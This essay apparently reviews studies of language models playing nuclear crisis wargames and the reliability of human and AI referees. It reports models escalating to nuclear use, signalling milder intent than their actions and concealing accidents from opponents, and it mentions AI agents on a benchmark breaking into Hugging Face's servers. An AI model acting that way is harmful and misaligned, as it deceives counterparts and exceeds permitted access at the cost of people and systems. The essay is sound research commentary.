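Counting nuclear attacks directly is clearer, but how serious the result looks depends on the unit. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 launched 12 nuclear attacks in ten games, which made up 0.2% of its actions. Anywhere from one game to all ten could have included a nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario.

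GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. It once justified a full nuclear attack by saying that it just wanted peace in the world. Another time it wrote out the opening text of *Star Wars* as its private reasoning and then started peace negotiations. A player choosing at random from 27 actions would pick each about 4% of the time, so GPT-4-Base's nuclear use may reflect haphazard choices more than aggression.

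### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their developers have since released newer models, so the results describe these versions rather than the current ones.

In each game, two models played the leaders of Alpha and Beta, nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had the better nuclear forces and Beta the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

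On each turn, a model assesses itself and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next action, signals what it intends to do, and then chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Of the 30 options, eight are concessions, up to complete surrender, and ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital. The program gives each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only descriptions.

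Both sides move at once. The side that chose the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. The program therefore rewards a side for escalating further than its opponent, and the models can see the territorial balance change as they play.

The briefings also encourage escalation. In the scenario about alliances, for example, Payne tells the players that inaction or backing down will look like strategic weakness. This makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, and that only 6.9% of choices were to return to the starting position. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models think any concession would ruin their reputation. Both explanations are possible, but the game also gave the models good reasons not to concede.

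Payne's evidence of deception has a similar limitation. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. But according to the paper's appendix, neither side sees the other's signal until both have moved, so a mild signal couldn't disguise an attack on the same turn. It could only affect what the opponent expected later.

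The game also includes accidents. When a model chooses any nuclear option, the program may replace it with one that is one to three steps more severe. The chance of this is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the model's assessment of the risk of miscalculation. Only the player whose action was changed is told that it was an accident, and no model ever told its opponent. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

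GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games. It had chosen a final warning in one and several limited strikes in the other, but the program escalated both choices to full nuclear war. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately.

### What the 95% and 76% count

Payne reports that 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. These figures include every game in which either side crossed the threshold. His figures for individual models are lower because each covers only that model's own actions in the 14 times it played a side, including both sides of one game against itself.

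| Threshold on Payne's scale | Games in which either side reached it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |

Accounts of Payne's study have confused games in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling with games in which both did. Panda and Reddie write that at least one side did so in 95% of games. In Payne's paper, at least one side did so in every game, and both sides did so in 95%.

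Twenty of the 21 games (95%) counted as involving nuclear use. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. But "use" is slightly misleading, because a threat to destroy cities has a value of 850 and so passes the threshold of 450 even if nobody has fired a weapon. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before any nuclear use, so as many as three of the 20 games may have had no nuclear attack. An accident could also move a player past the threshold, because limited nuclear use is only one step above a nuclear threat.

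One of the game's rules also makes limited nuclear use more attractive. Until someone crosses the 450 threshold, the program treats a threat against cities as an ordinary nuclear threat, worth 350, when it calculates territory. After that, the threat counts in full. Payne intended this to preserve the barrier between conventional and nuclear war, but it also means that a player's strongest threats gain most of their value once someone has used a nuclear weapon.

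For these reasons, "AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of crises" is a poor summary of the result. The result still matters, because even 17 games out of 21 would be a very high rate, and the models usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools rather than as something forbidden.

### Deadlines

Payne's best-known result is that Claude won less often, and GPT-5.2 more often, when games had a deadline. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Excluding games in which a model played a copy of itself, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one.

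These two changes come largely from the games between Claude and GPT-5.2. Claude beat GPT-5.2 three times without deadlines and lost to it three times with them. Against Gemini, Claude's record fell only from 3–0 to 2–1.

GPT-5.2's behavior is better evidence than its win rate. In games against other models, it reached the level of nuclear use in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. The average value of GPT-5.2's actions rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198, so whatever changed between the two sets of games affected GPT-5.2 far more.

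The deadline may not have caused the escalation. Payne never ran the same scenario with and without a time limit, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. In one, he tells both players that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, he mentions the nuclear taboo but adds that a government facing destruction must consider all options.

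Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn of the first of these scenarios, which was roughly what the briefing recommended. Claude began the same scenario by returning to the starting position, because the briefing also said that the intelligence had significant gaps. The two models interpreted the same instructions very differently, which is evidence that escalation depends on the model as well as the game.

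A deadline also removes the consequences of the last move. In a contest for mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. A real government that took the deposits this way would still have to deal with the aftermath. People may respond to the end of a game too, so SIGNAL's researchers repeated their analysis without the game's final round.

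### Models that found a way out

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a very different experience. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's results.

In the first version of League and Dawson's game, the players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. There were nuclear demonstrations, but the two states avoided war. In the second version, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

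They suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than from the model's disposition. They also admit that a few runs of each version can't establish this, and that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: it had free-form moves and no assigned goals. The third version is the most informative because nuclear use occurred while moves were still free-form, so a menu of options can't be necessary for it. If Red kept its new weapons in that version, though, the weapons and the objective may have jointly caused the escalation.

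An AI player can also be more cautious than people. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the National Security Institute's Taiwan game of December 2023. Nine people played senior American officials, and GPT-4 separately played the same nine roles. The crisis began when an American destroyer broke down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships surrounded it.

The human council ordered the navy to reach the destroyer, using lethal force if necessary. The council later escorted merchant ships through the strait, launched a cyber operation against Chinese jamming and imposed massive sanctions. GPT-4 told the navy to avoid offensive action, sanctioned only some Chinese commanders and relied on high-level diplomacy. It also proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication. The humans hadn't considered these plans but said they would often have adopted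 them.

Human players played China against both councils. China backed down against the human council, but against GPT-4 it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, and prepared to invade Taiwan itself. GPT-4 would have appeared safer on an escalation score based on each council's own moves, even though its game ended in a war. The human council had decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, so its aggressive signals may have protected islands it was willing to lose.

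One game can't show that caution invites attack. Jaffer and Jones point out that the China team consisted of Americans, who may have been mirror-imaging, and wasn't fully separated from the human council's discussions. The GPT-4 result is a little stronger because it agrees with Rivera's. The same model, or a version of it, used almost no violence in one game and avoided confrontation in another with a very different design.

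### How easily the rate changes

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested whether a model's escalation rate is a fixed property, which small changes to the instructions shouldn't affect much. The test used the neutral version of Rivera's game and Mistral 7B, a small model with relatively little safety training. Elbaum and Panter tried two kinds of change, ten runs at a time.

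| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted worked much better than giving it facts about escalation. Scores still rose during the game, reaching 6.5 on the final day with that instruction and 11.1 without it.

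Lowering the temperature makes a model's less likely choices even less likely. If a model has a 1% chance of launching a nuclear strike on some turn at temperature 1, and its only options are to strike or not, the chance falls to about 0.01% at temperature 0.5. A lower temperature would therefore help if the model escalates only occasionally, but it would make escalation more likely if that is already the model's most likely choice.

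Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. They tested one model in one scenario, and as they acknowledge, the game didn't measure whether the nations achieved their other aims. GPT-4's results over Taiwan show why that matters. Elbaum and Panter do show that a developer or a government can shift an escalation rate by half with a sentence or a setting, and an opponent of AI could presumably shift it the other way.

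Wording can matter even when nobody intends it to. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a version of the US–China crisis from Lamparth's game and asked for free-form advice. They scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. As a guide to the scale, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing a text's meaning while keeping its form produced 0.37.

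All five models gave answers to the same prompt that differed in substance as well as wording. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, the first was to withdraw the damaged destroyer and send no more personnel, while the second was to speed up the delivery of automated defences and let crews use flares and sound cannons. The answers also varied when the researchers set the temperature to 0 and only rephrased the prompt.

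The score doesn't measure escalation. Two recommendations can differ greatly in content and be equally peaceful, and both of those answers began with diplomacy at the United Nations. But if a synonym can change a model's advice, researchers need to test several wordings of each version of a game before they can attribute a difference between versions to something larger, such as Red's objective. League and Dawson did too few runs for that.

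### What people do in comparable games

Rivera and colleagues think their models were unusually reluctant to de-escalate compared with people in similar games. The political scientist Reid Pauly's study of records from American political-military wargames during the Cold War supports a contrast of this kind. He found that elite players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the scenario gave them reasons to.

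John Emery's work on RAND's games of the 1950s suggests that a game's design can weaken that reluctance. According to Rivera and colleagues, Emery linked automation to nuclear use and argued that players develop empathy when a realistic game makes them feel the weight of a decision. But people still made the choices in those games, and the computers of the time couldn't read a briefing or argue for a course of action. Emery's work is therefore evidence about how abstraction affects human players, and it doesn't show that machines are naturally aggressive, although people sometimes cite it for that claim.

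Human players aren't always restrained either. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports that most participants in a set of crisis games felt a natural pull to escalate as the conflict threatened to become a regional war, although few expected to gain from it.

Like Payne's game, SIGNAL has a fixed menu, a score for territory and a known final round, and people playing it also used nuclear weapons in most games. So the usual comparison between Payne's 95% and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 looks unfair. The proper baseline for Payne's models would be people playing the same game, but he didn't run any games with people.

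### Five explanations

Panda and Reddie think the models learned escalation from strategists' writing. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private, so those doubts would be missing from a model's public training text.

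This is plausible. In another of League and Dawson's experiments, a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before, which shows how strongly familiar text can affect play. But training text can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 presumably learned from much of the same strategic literature, and only one of them used nuclear weapons in Rivera's games. League and Dawson's models were surely trained on it too, and still found ways to avoid escalation until Red was ordered to win.

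Preference training probably matters as well. Payne suggests that it made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as explaining how such training produces escalation, which is nearly the reverse. Payne can't test his hypothesis from outside OpenAI, but GPT-5.2 did describe even its largest deliberate strikes as limited to military targets.

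The evidence that assigned objectives affect escalation is stronger than three small sets of runs would suggest. When Rivera and colleagues reran their neutral scenario without giving the nations any goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. Its average escalation score didn't change significantly, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 already took too few violent actions for a reduction to show. In the Snow Globe games, armed conflict was also much more common when both leaders had hawkish goals.

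Fixed menus may encourage escalation by listing options that players would never have thought of themselves. A third of Payne's options are nuclear, including a nuclear demonstration. Reddie and Goldblum's survey may have had the same problem, since it gave some respondents more nuclear options than others. But listing nuclear options isn't enough on its own to make a player choose them. The councils' form in the Taiwan game listed tactical and strategic nuclear strikes, and GPT-4 recommended neither.

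Deadlines are the explanation with the weakest evidence so far, despite the size of the effect, because Payne changed so much else at the same time. They also can't explain Claude's escalation, which went just as far without them.

Models may also escalate because they treat the scenario as a game. Rivera and colleagues normally told the models that their actions would have real consequences. When they said instead that everything was a simulation with no effect on human lives, average scores didn't change significantly, and GPT-3.5's severe actions may have become rarer. If models used nuclear weapons because nobody could get hurt, one would expect them to escalate more in the simulation version. But a sentence in a prompt may not determine how a model treats a situation. Eight countries named after colours look like a game however the prompt describes them, and a model may continue any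 text about two hostile states and a list of weapons as a story in which somebody fires them.

### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose a first step, which is to take one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu. This is a factorial experiment, one that tests every combination of several features. It could include deadlines and awareness of the game at little extra cost. With Maren and Tolvia, the versions might be:

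| Feature | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Each government sets its own aims | Tolvia must settle the dispute over the strait on its terms |
| Moves | Players write their own | Players choose from 30 options |
| Deadline | Players don't know when play will end | Players know that play ends after turn 12 |
| Awareness | The briefing presents the crisis as real | The briefing says that it is a game |

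Every game would actually stop after turn 12, so that all games have the same number of turns in which to go nuclear. The briefings would otherwise be the same, and the deadline version wouldn't hint that the enemy is about to attack. Four features with two versions each make 16 combinations. Fifty games of each combination would be 800 games, with 400 for each version of a feature. By the formula used earlier for small games, researchers could then reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in nuclear use.

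Combinations of these factors matter more than their separate effects. Suppose that nuclear use occurs in 5% of games without an assigned objective, whether or not players choose from a menu. With an objective, it occurs in 10% of games when players write their own moves and in 60% when they choose from a menu. On average, the objective adds 30 points and the menu adds 25, but each adds little without the other, so it would be a mistake to ask which one causes escalation. Detecting a combined effect takes more data than detecting a separate one. With 800 games, a study could reliably detect it only if the objective's effect differed by about 20 points between games with and without a menu.

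The comparison could be skewed because menu options have a preset severity, while someone has to judge the severity of freely written moves. To reduce this problem, the organisers could rewrite menu choices as ordinary orders and have people rate all the moves without knowing which version they came from. They should also test each combination with about ten wordings of the briefing, given Shrivastava and colleagues' findings. The rules shouldn't reward a side for choosing the more extreme action, and if the game includes accidents, the analysis should use what the player chose before the accident.

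Running the whole experiment on several models would show how much escalation depends on the model. It would make sense to speak of a disposition if GPT-5.2's successor were more restrained than Gemini's in nearly all 16 combinations, but not if their order kept changing.

Researchers can't remove the influence of a model's training text by changing the briefing, so they need to test it separately. They could take an open-weight model and train one copy further on histories of crises that ended in compromise, and another on the same amount of unrelated text. If Panda and Reddie's explanation is right, the first copy should escalate less than the second, including in scenarios unlike any of the histories.

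Human teams could also play a few of the combinations. Comparing 50 teams ordered to settle the dispute with 50 left to set their own aims would reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more. That would still be enough to detect the effect of an order to win if it influenced people nearly as strongly as it seemed to influence League and Dawson's models.

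## The referee's influence on the outcome

In two of Payne's games, a program turned GPT-5.2's more limited choices into full nuclear war. In most wargames a person or a team makes the rulings, and their influence is harder to see because the players hear the rulings as reports of what happened.

### Ways to settle a move

Methods of adjudication differ mainly in how much freedom the referee has. Under rigid adjudication, rules and data that the designers chose beforehand determine every result. Under free adjudication, the referee decides from professional judgement and experience. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give an initial result that the lead referee can modify or overrule. The U.S. Naval War College compares the rigid method to chess and the free method to judging an art show. It often uses the free method because its operational and strategic games depend more on expert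 judgement than on prescriptive rules.

Organisers also choose whether the players take part in adjudication. In closed adjudication, the referees decide the result without them. In open adjudication, both teams are present and the players settle the result in something like a facilitated discussion.

A panel can replace the single referee. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a method from the wargame designer Tom Mouat in which all participants independently estimate a move's chance of success and reveal their estimates at the same time. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median estimate becomes the odds, so one extreme estimate has little effect. The organisers also record how far apart the estimates were, since disagreement can be informative.

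### One private offer under four methods

Suppose Maren's cabinet privately offers to withdraw its ships from the strait if Tolvia releases the tanker. Nobody plays Tolvia in this version of the game, so control decides how its government reacts. Whenever the method needs a die roll, control rolls a 10 on a 20-sided die.

| Method | Ruling | Start of the next turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid | The rulebook gives private offers a 60% chance, so a roll of 9 or more succeeds. Tolvia accepts. | The tanker is free, and Maren's cabinet discusses how fast to bring the ships home. |
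| Semi-rigid | The lead referee keeps this result but decides that Tolvia's coastguard takes two days to obey. | Maren's ships are leaving while Tolvia still holds the tanker, and ministers suspect a trick. |
| Free | The referee thinks Tolvia would see the offer as weakness, and rules that it publishes the text. | Maren's voters are furious, and the cabinet considers sending a second frigate. |
| Panel | Estimates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% have a median of 40%, so only 13 or more succeeds. Tolvia refuses. | The ships stay, but the private channel remains open. |

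These games will have little in common by the third turn. An analyst who looked only at their endings might conclude that the cabinet in the free game was the most aggressive, although all four cabinets made the same offer.

Open adjudication would require a team to play Tolvia. It also suits this move badly, because Tolvia's players would discuss the offer with the people who made it and learn whether Maren means what it says, when they should have to guess.

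### The referee as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, argues that referees become the dominant players in games about unfamiliar strategic problems. The argument has six steps:

1. In a conventional battle, physics and the statistics of many past engagements limit what can happen, so a referee can choose or roll dice among known outcomes.
2. Novel strategic problems have no such physics or statistics. Downes-Martin's example is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, which has happened roughly zero times.
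3. The referee therefore has to decide what *could* happen as well as what does.
4. The referee knows no more than the players about how such a conflict works. If the referee's expert advisers do know more, the organisers should have made them the players.
5. The referee also decides what each team learns, and players can respond only to what they learn.
6. Someone whose beliefs determine both how the world works and what everyone knows about it has more influence than any other player.

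Downes-Martin concludes that such games give compelling but unreliable results. He adds that organisers tend to choose senior people as referees, and that successful, experienced people are often overconfident in situations they have never faced.

Most of this is convincing for the game above, where control decided how Tolvia reacted. A live Red team would make that decision instead, leaving the referee smaller questions, such as whether the offer leaks. How much unreliability matters also depends on the game's purpose. Researchers studying why ministers make concessions need a plausible reply from Tolvia, but not necessarily the one a real government would give. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants at a Naval War College forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes rather than predictions.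 But if the researchers want to know whether private offers work, the referee's ruling determines the answer.

The forum also discussed a case in which control may have caused a nuclear attack. Reid Pauly described one of the few Cold War games in his study in which players used nuclear weapons. The Red team, playing the Soviet Union, had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency plan but never got the chance to give the order. One participant thought control should have asked Red whether to go ahead, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. Anyone counting nuclear use in these games would probably record the strike as the players' decision.

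Downes-Martin's remedy is to treat referees as players and analyse their decisions too. He also wants analysts to concentrate on what players believed and what they meant their moves to signal. The college partly followed this approach in a nuclear game in 2009. Analysts compared the message each side intended to send with the message its adversary received, but they didn't study the referees in the same way.

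#### Transparency and rotation

A common reply is that open reasoning limits the referee's power. At the forum, Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, recommended that experts debate each outcome where everyone can hear them. In the war college's Halsey programme, a series of student wargames, both teams can consult most of the tables that determine combat results. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the college, argued that even free adjudication follows rules, though each expert has built them up from personal experience.

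Transparency lets players challenge a ruling and lets analysts discount it later, but it doesn't make the ruling better informed. A published table that gives private offers a 60% chance of success is still somebody's guess, and it affects every game that uses it.

Large games also leave referees little time for debate. Players in one of the college's games, Global 14B, submitted an average of 683 orders per move. When a game has two moves a day, the referees get about two hours per move, so they would have to settle almost six orders a minute.

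According to Epstein, the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook on influence wargames recommends rotating referees. Rotation lets analysts see one referee's bias by comparison with the others, but it can't reveal a bias they all share, such as the belief that Tolvia respects only force. Changing referees during a game can also give Tolvia a new personality every turn, so researchers would do better to rotate them between games.

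### Why diplomacy is harder to judge than combat

Referees can use tables to estimate losses in combat. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes how the Naval War College brings military and scientific experts together to agree on probabilities for common engagements. Combat models can still be badly wrong. In an essay included by Weuve and colleagues, Robert Rubel recalls that players commanding Blue's air forces kept complaining about the results from a RAND simulation because they knew what their aircraft could do. His staff eventually found that the simulation gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, because programmers had written that rule before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use.

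Referees have no comparable table for private offers. Governments keep many historical cases secret, and each case involves different leaders with different interests. Governments also tend to make offers that they expect to succeed, so even a complete record would give a misleading success rate for an offer made in desperation. Burns and colleagues describe similar problems with deterrence, where a referee has to work out what a team was trying to prevent and whether its action affected the adversary's choice. Referees also have no rules or tables for the effect of information campaigns on public opinion.

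The referee therefore relies on an image of the foreign government, which can bring stereotyped play into a game even if the players avoid it. Suppose the referee believes that Tolvians despise concessions. Every private offer then fails, Maren's players stop making them, and the game ends with a report that Tolvia can't be reasoned with. That conclusion will look like something the players discovered. A referee who mirror-images Tolvia would accept any offer that seemed fair in Maren, and the game might end with a recommendation to make more of them.

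With a live Red team, organisers can avoid some of these rulings. They can ask Red's players what they thought the offer meant and compare the answer with what Maren's cabinet intended. Burns and colleagues warn that surveys may lack detail or influence which options players consider, but surveys are still better evidence of how those players understood the offer than a referee's guess.

### Replaying 378 actions with different referees

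It's hard to measure how consistent human referees are, because a person who rules on the same move twice will probably remember the first ruling. An AI referee can rule again without that memory, so Epstein was able to replay 378 player actions from nine games under different methods.

The games were about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script of 42 actions per game. Each action came with the player's estimate of its chance of success and a list of points for and against it. A referee turned these into a target number and a modifier. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the target. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the referee.

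Under the rigid method, an action with a stated chance of p per cent had the target

target = round((100 − p) / 5) + 1

The modifier was the number of points in favour minus the number against, limited to between −3 and +3, plus an adjustment for resources. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance, which gave a target of 9. The modifier was +2 and the roll was 10, so the total of 12 succeeded. Under the free method, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same action a target of 12 and no modifier, so a roll of 10 failed.

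Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge could adjust the rulebook's numbers if it explained why. Epstein ran two judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and later reran each on the same actions.

| Comparison | Outcomes that changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes that changed, free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus against its own re-run | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini against its own re-run | 6.1% | 13.5% |
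| Opus against Gemini | 7.7% | 17.5% |

In a game of 42 actions, rerunning the same judge would change about six outcomes under the free method and one to three under the semi-rigid one. Epstein expected a judge that starts from a rulebook's number to vary less, so the useful result is how much less. Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

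These percentages understate how often the rulings differed, because two different rulings lead to different outcomes only when the roll falls between the numbers they require. In the example, the action needed a roll of at least 7 under the rulebook and at least 12 under Gemini's ruling, so the outcome would differ only on rolls from 7 to 11, a quarter of the possible rolls.

#### A steady total that hides changes

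Epstein also had a panel of four models from different developers judge every action, with the median of their implied odds as the ruling. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only the success rate would have missed nearly all of them. Some of the 40 changes were probably random, and Epstein didn't run the panel again to find out how many.

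The panel's internal disagreement didn't help identify unstable rulings. Outcomes changed about as often when its members gave similar odds as when they gave very different ones (correlation 0.02). The models could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Mouat's advice to record the spread of odds was meant for people, so it may still be useful with a human panel.

Changed rulings sometimes affected the exercise's published findings. One finding, that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games in which it held changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. Another finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every referee's first run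 and in eight in one rerun.

Epstein suggests that findings based on few rulings are easier to overturn. That is sensible, but an action's chance of success also matters. One finding depended on only 11 rulings, yet it never moved by more than one game. If an action is almost certain to succeed, a different referee will usually let it succeed too, so a finding can hold even if it depends on that action alone.

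#### Stability and correctness

The experiment measured how much rulings change, so it can't show which ones were right. A rigid rulebook gives consistent rulings even if every number in it is wrong. Epstein's rulebook also favoured the players. They claimed an average success rate of 59%, but the rules gave them 74%, partly because the modifier counted arguments without weighing them. A player who listed three arguments in favour and none against would gain 15 percentage points, however weak the arguments were.

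Epstein tested one exercise, with scripted players who couldn't react when an outcome changed. In a live game, an early change could alter everything that followed, so the effect on a whole game may be larger than these figures indicate. The re-runs were six weeks after the first runs, so model updates may have caused some of the changes.

Epstein tested an exercise from the Long Game Project, a consultancy he founded that could profit if more organisations adopted these methods. The experiment is still the most direct evidence available on how adjudication methods affect AI referees, but someone without that financial interest should repeat it with other games.

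### When one model plays and referees

No model in Epstein's experiment judged its own play, but systems such as Snow Globe can both play a country and evaluate the results, which adds ways for a game to go wrong.

Epstein cites research by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models tend to prefer their own text, and that this preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising it. If one model plays Maren and also referees the game, it may rate Maren's offer as persuasive partly because it would have written the offer the same way.

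Mistakes shared by the player and the referee are probably a bigger problem. Suppose the model wrongly believes that Tolvia's coastguard always obeys the president. It orders the coastguard to release the tanker when playing the president, then rules as referee that the order succeeds. A human referee who knew the coastguard might have objected. If the same model referees and plays both governments, the whole game follows from one set of beliefs, and its consistency could easily look like realism.

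Secrets are also harder to keep when the same model plays and referees. The referee has to know where Tolvia's submarine is, but Maren's players must not. Organisers can run the player and the referee as separate copies with different information, but the copies will still share beliefs. Choosing a referee model from another developer should reduce the problem of a model favouring its own text. It may do less about shared beliefs, since Epstein's two judges differed from each other only slightly more than each differed from itself when re-run.

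People in the game may not correct these errors. Compton and colleagues think players can question and debate a human referee's reasoning, but often accept a model's ruling unchallenged. They would use models to prepare tables of likely combat results and to work out which sensors can detect which forces, and leave the final judgement to people. This division seems sensible because what a sensor can detect depends mostly on physics, unlike how a foreign government will react.

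### Checking the rulings

The easiest safeguard is for referees to log the reasons for their rulings. In his essay in *Wargame Pathologies*, Rubel asks referees to keep track of the major assumptions behind their rulings. He gives the example of a referee who lets a Marine brigade join its equipment at sea, although nobody has shown this is possible. In the free version of Maren's game, the log might read: "Assumed that Tolvia sees private offers as weakness; no past case found." An analyst who read this would know not to report Tolvia's reaction as a finding.

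Several referees can rule on a move separately before they discuss it. As with rival Red teams, this helps only if they think differently. Comparing their rulings also shows which ones depend on who is refereeing, especially if the organisers keep each referee's original estimate as well as the median.

Epstein proposes that organisers publish a statement describing the method, the referee, how often a second run changes the rulings, and how many rulings support each main conclusion. Suppose Maren's organisers conclude that private offers end the crisis, based on one successful offer in each of five games. If a re-run has a 15% chance of changing each of those five rulings, independently of the others, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If the chance for each ruling is 4%, which is closer to Epstein's semi-rigid results, the chance that at least one changes is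 about 18%.

With human referees, organisers can give the saved moves to a second person who hasn't seen the first rulings. Epstein plans a similar check, in which two wargamers will judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's decisions. He calls this the only test of which rulings are right. However, the wargamers have no correct answers to consult either, so the check will show only whether they agree with the models.

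When a conclusion depends on a single ruling, organisers can play the next turn both ways. One group of players would learn that Tolvia had accepted Maren's offer, and a similar group would learn that Tolvia had published it. If both groups send a second frigate, that decision probably didn't depend on the referee's ruling.

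## From a simulated adversary to a real one

Suppose Maren's organisers have logged every ruling and changed referees between games, and the simulated Tolvia still rejects Maren's private offer in 90 games out of 100. Maren's government wants to know what the real Tolvia would do. An official who answers that it would probably reject the offer too is relying on an argument like this:

1. In the games, the simulated Tolvia rejected the offer.
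2. The simulated Tolvia resembles the real one in whatever decides its answer.
3. The game resembles the real crisis in whatever affects that answer.
4. So the real Tolvia would probably reject the offer.

A conclusion about how a real adversary would behave is a forecast, and forecasts are the kind of claim that needs the most evidence. Most of the evidence that organisers collect, however, only shows what happened in the games.

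### What the argument needs

Establishing what happened in the games is the easy part. Organisers need to keep a full record of play and check that Tolvia still rejects the offer with different wording, players and referees.

The simulated Tolvia needs to match the real one only in the things that affect the answer, perhaps how badly Tolvia needs fuel and how much its president fears looking weak. Red can be wrong about Tolvia's navy if the navy doesn't affect the answer. The best evidence would be a record of the same Red team or model predicting Tolvia's earlier decisions without knowing them, including some that surprised most observers. Organisers hardly ever have such a record. They usually have specialists who found the play convincing, as in the Arctic game, but a move can look convincing for the wrong reasons.

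The game also has to give Red the information, choices, time and risks that the real government would have. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) warns against extrapolating from Payne's nuclear games to the real world, because the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation. Organisers can test whether some features matter by changing them and playing again. If Tolvia rejects the offer under a deadline but accepts it without one, they know to find out whether the real crisis has a deadline. They can't test the effect of fearing a real war this way, because no version of the game contains that fear.

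A rejection in the game is weaker evidence about the real Tolvia if Red was likely to reject the offer anyway. Suppose Red's players know Tolvia fairly well, and have an 80% chance of rejecting the offer if the real Tolvia would reject it and a 40% chance if it would accept. A rejection in the game then doubles the odds that Tolvia would reject the offer, so a minister who put the chance at 50% should raise it to about 67%. But a model briefed never to look weak might reject the offer whatever the real Tolvia would do. In that case the minister should stay at 50%, however many games the model plays.

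### When the adversary doesn't have to be accurate

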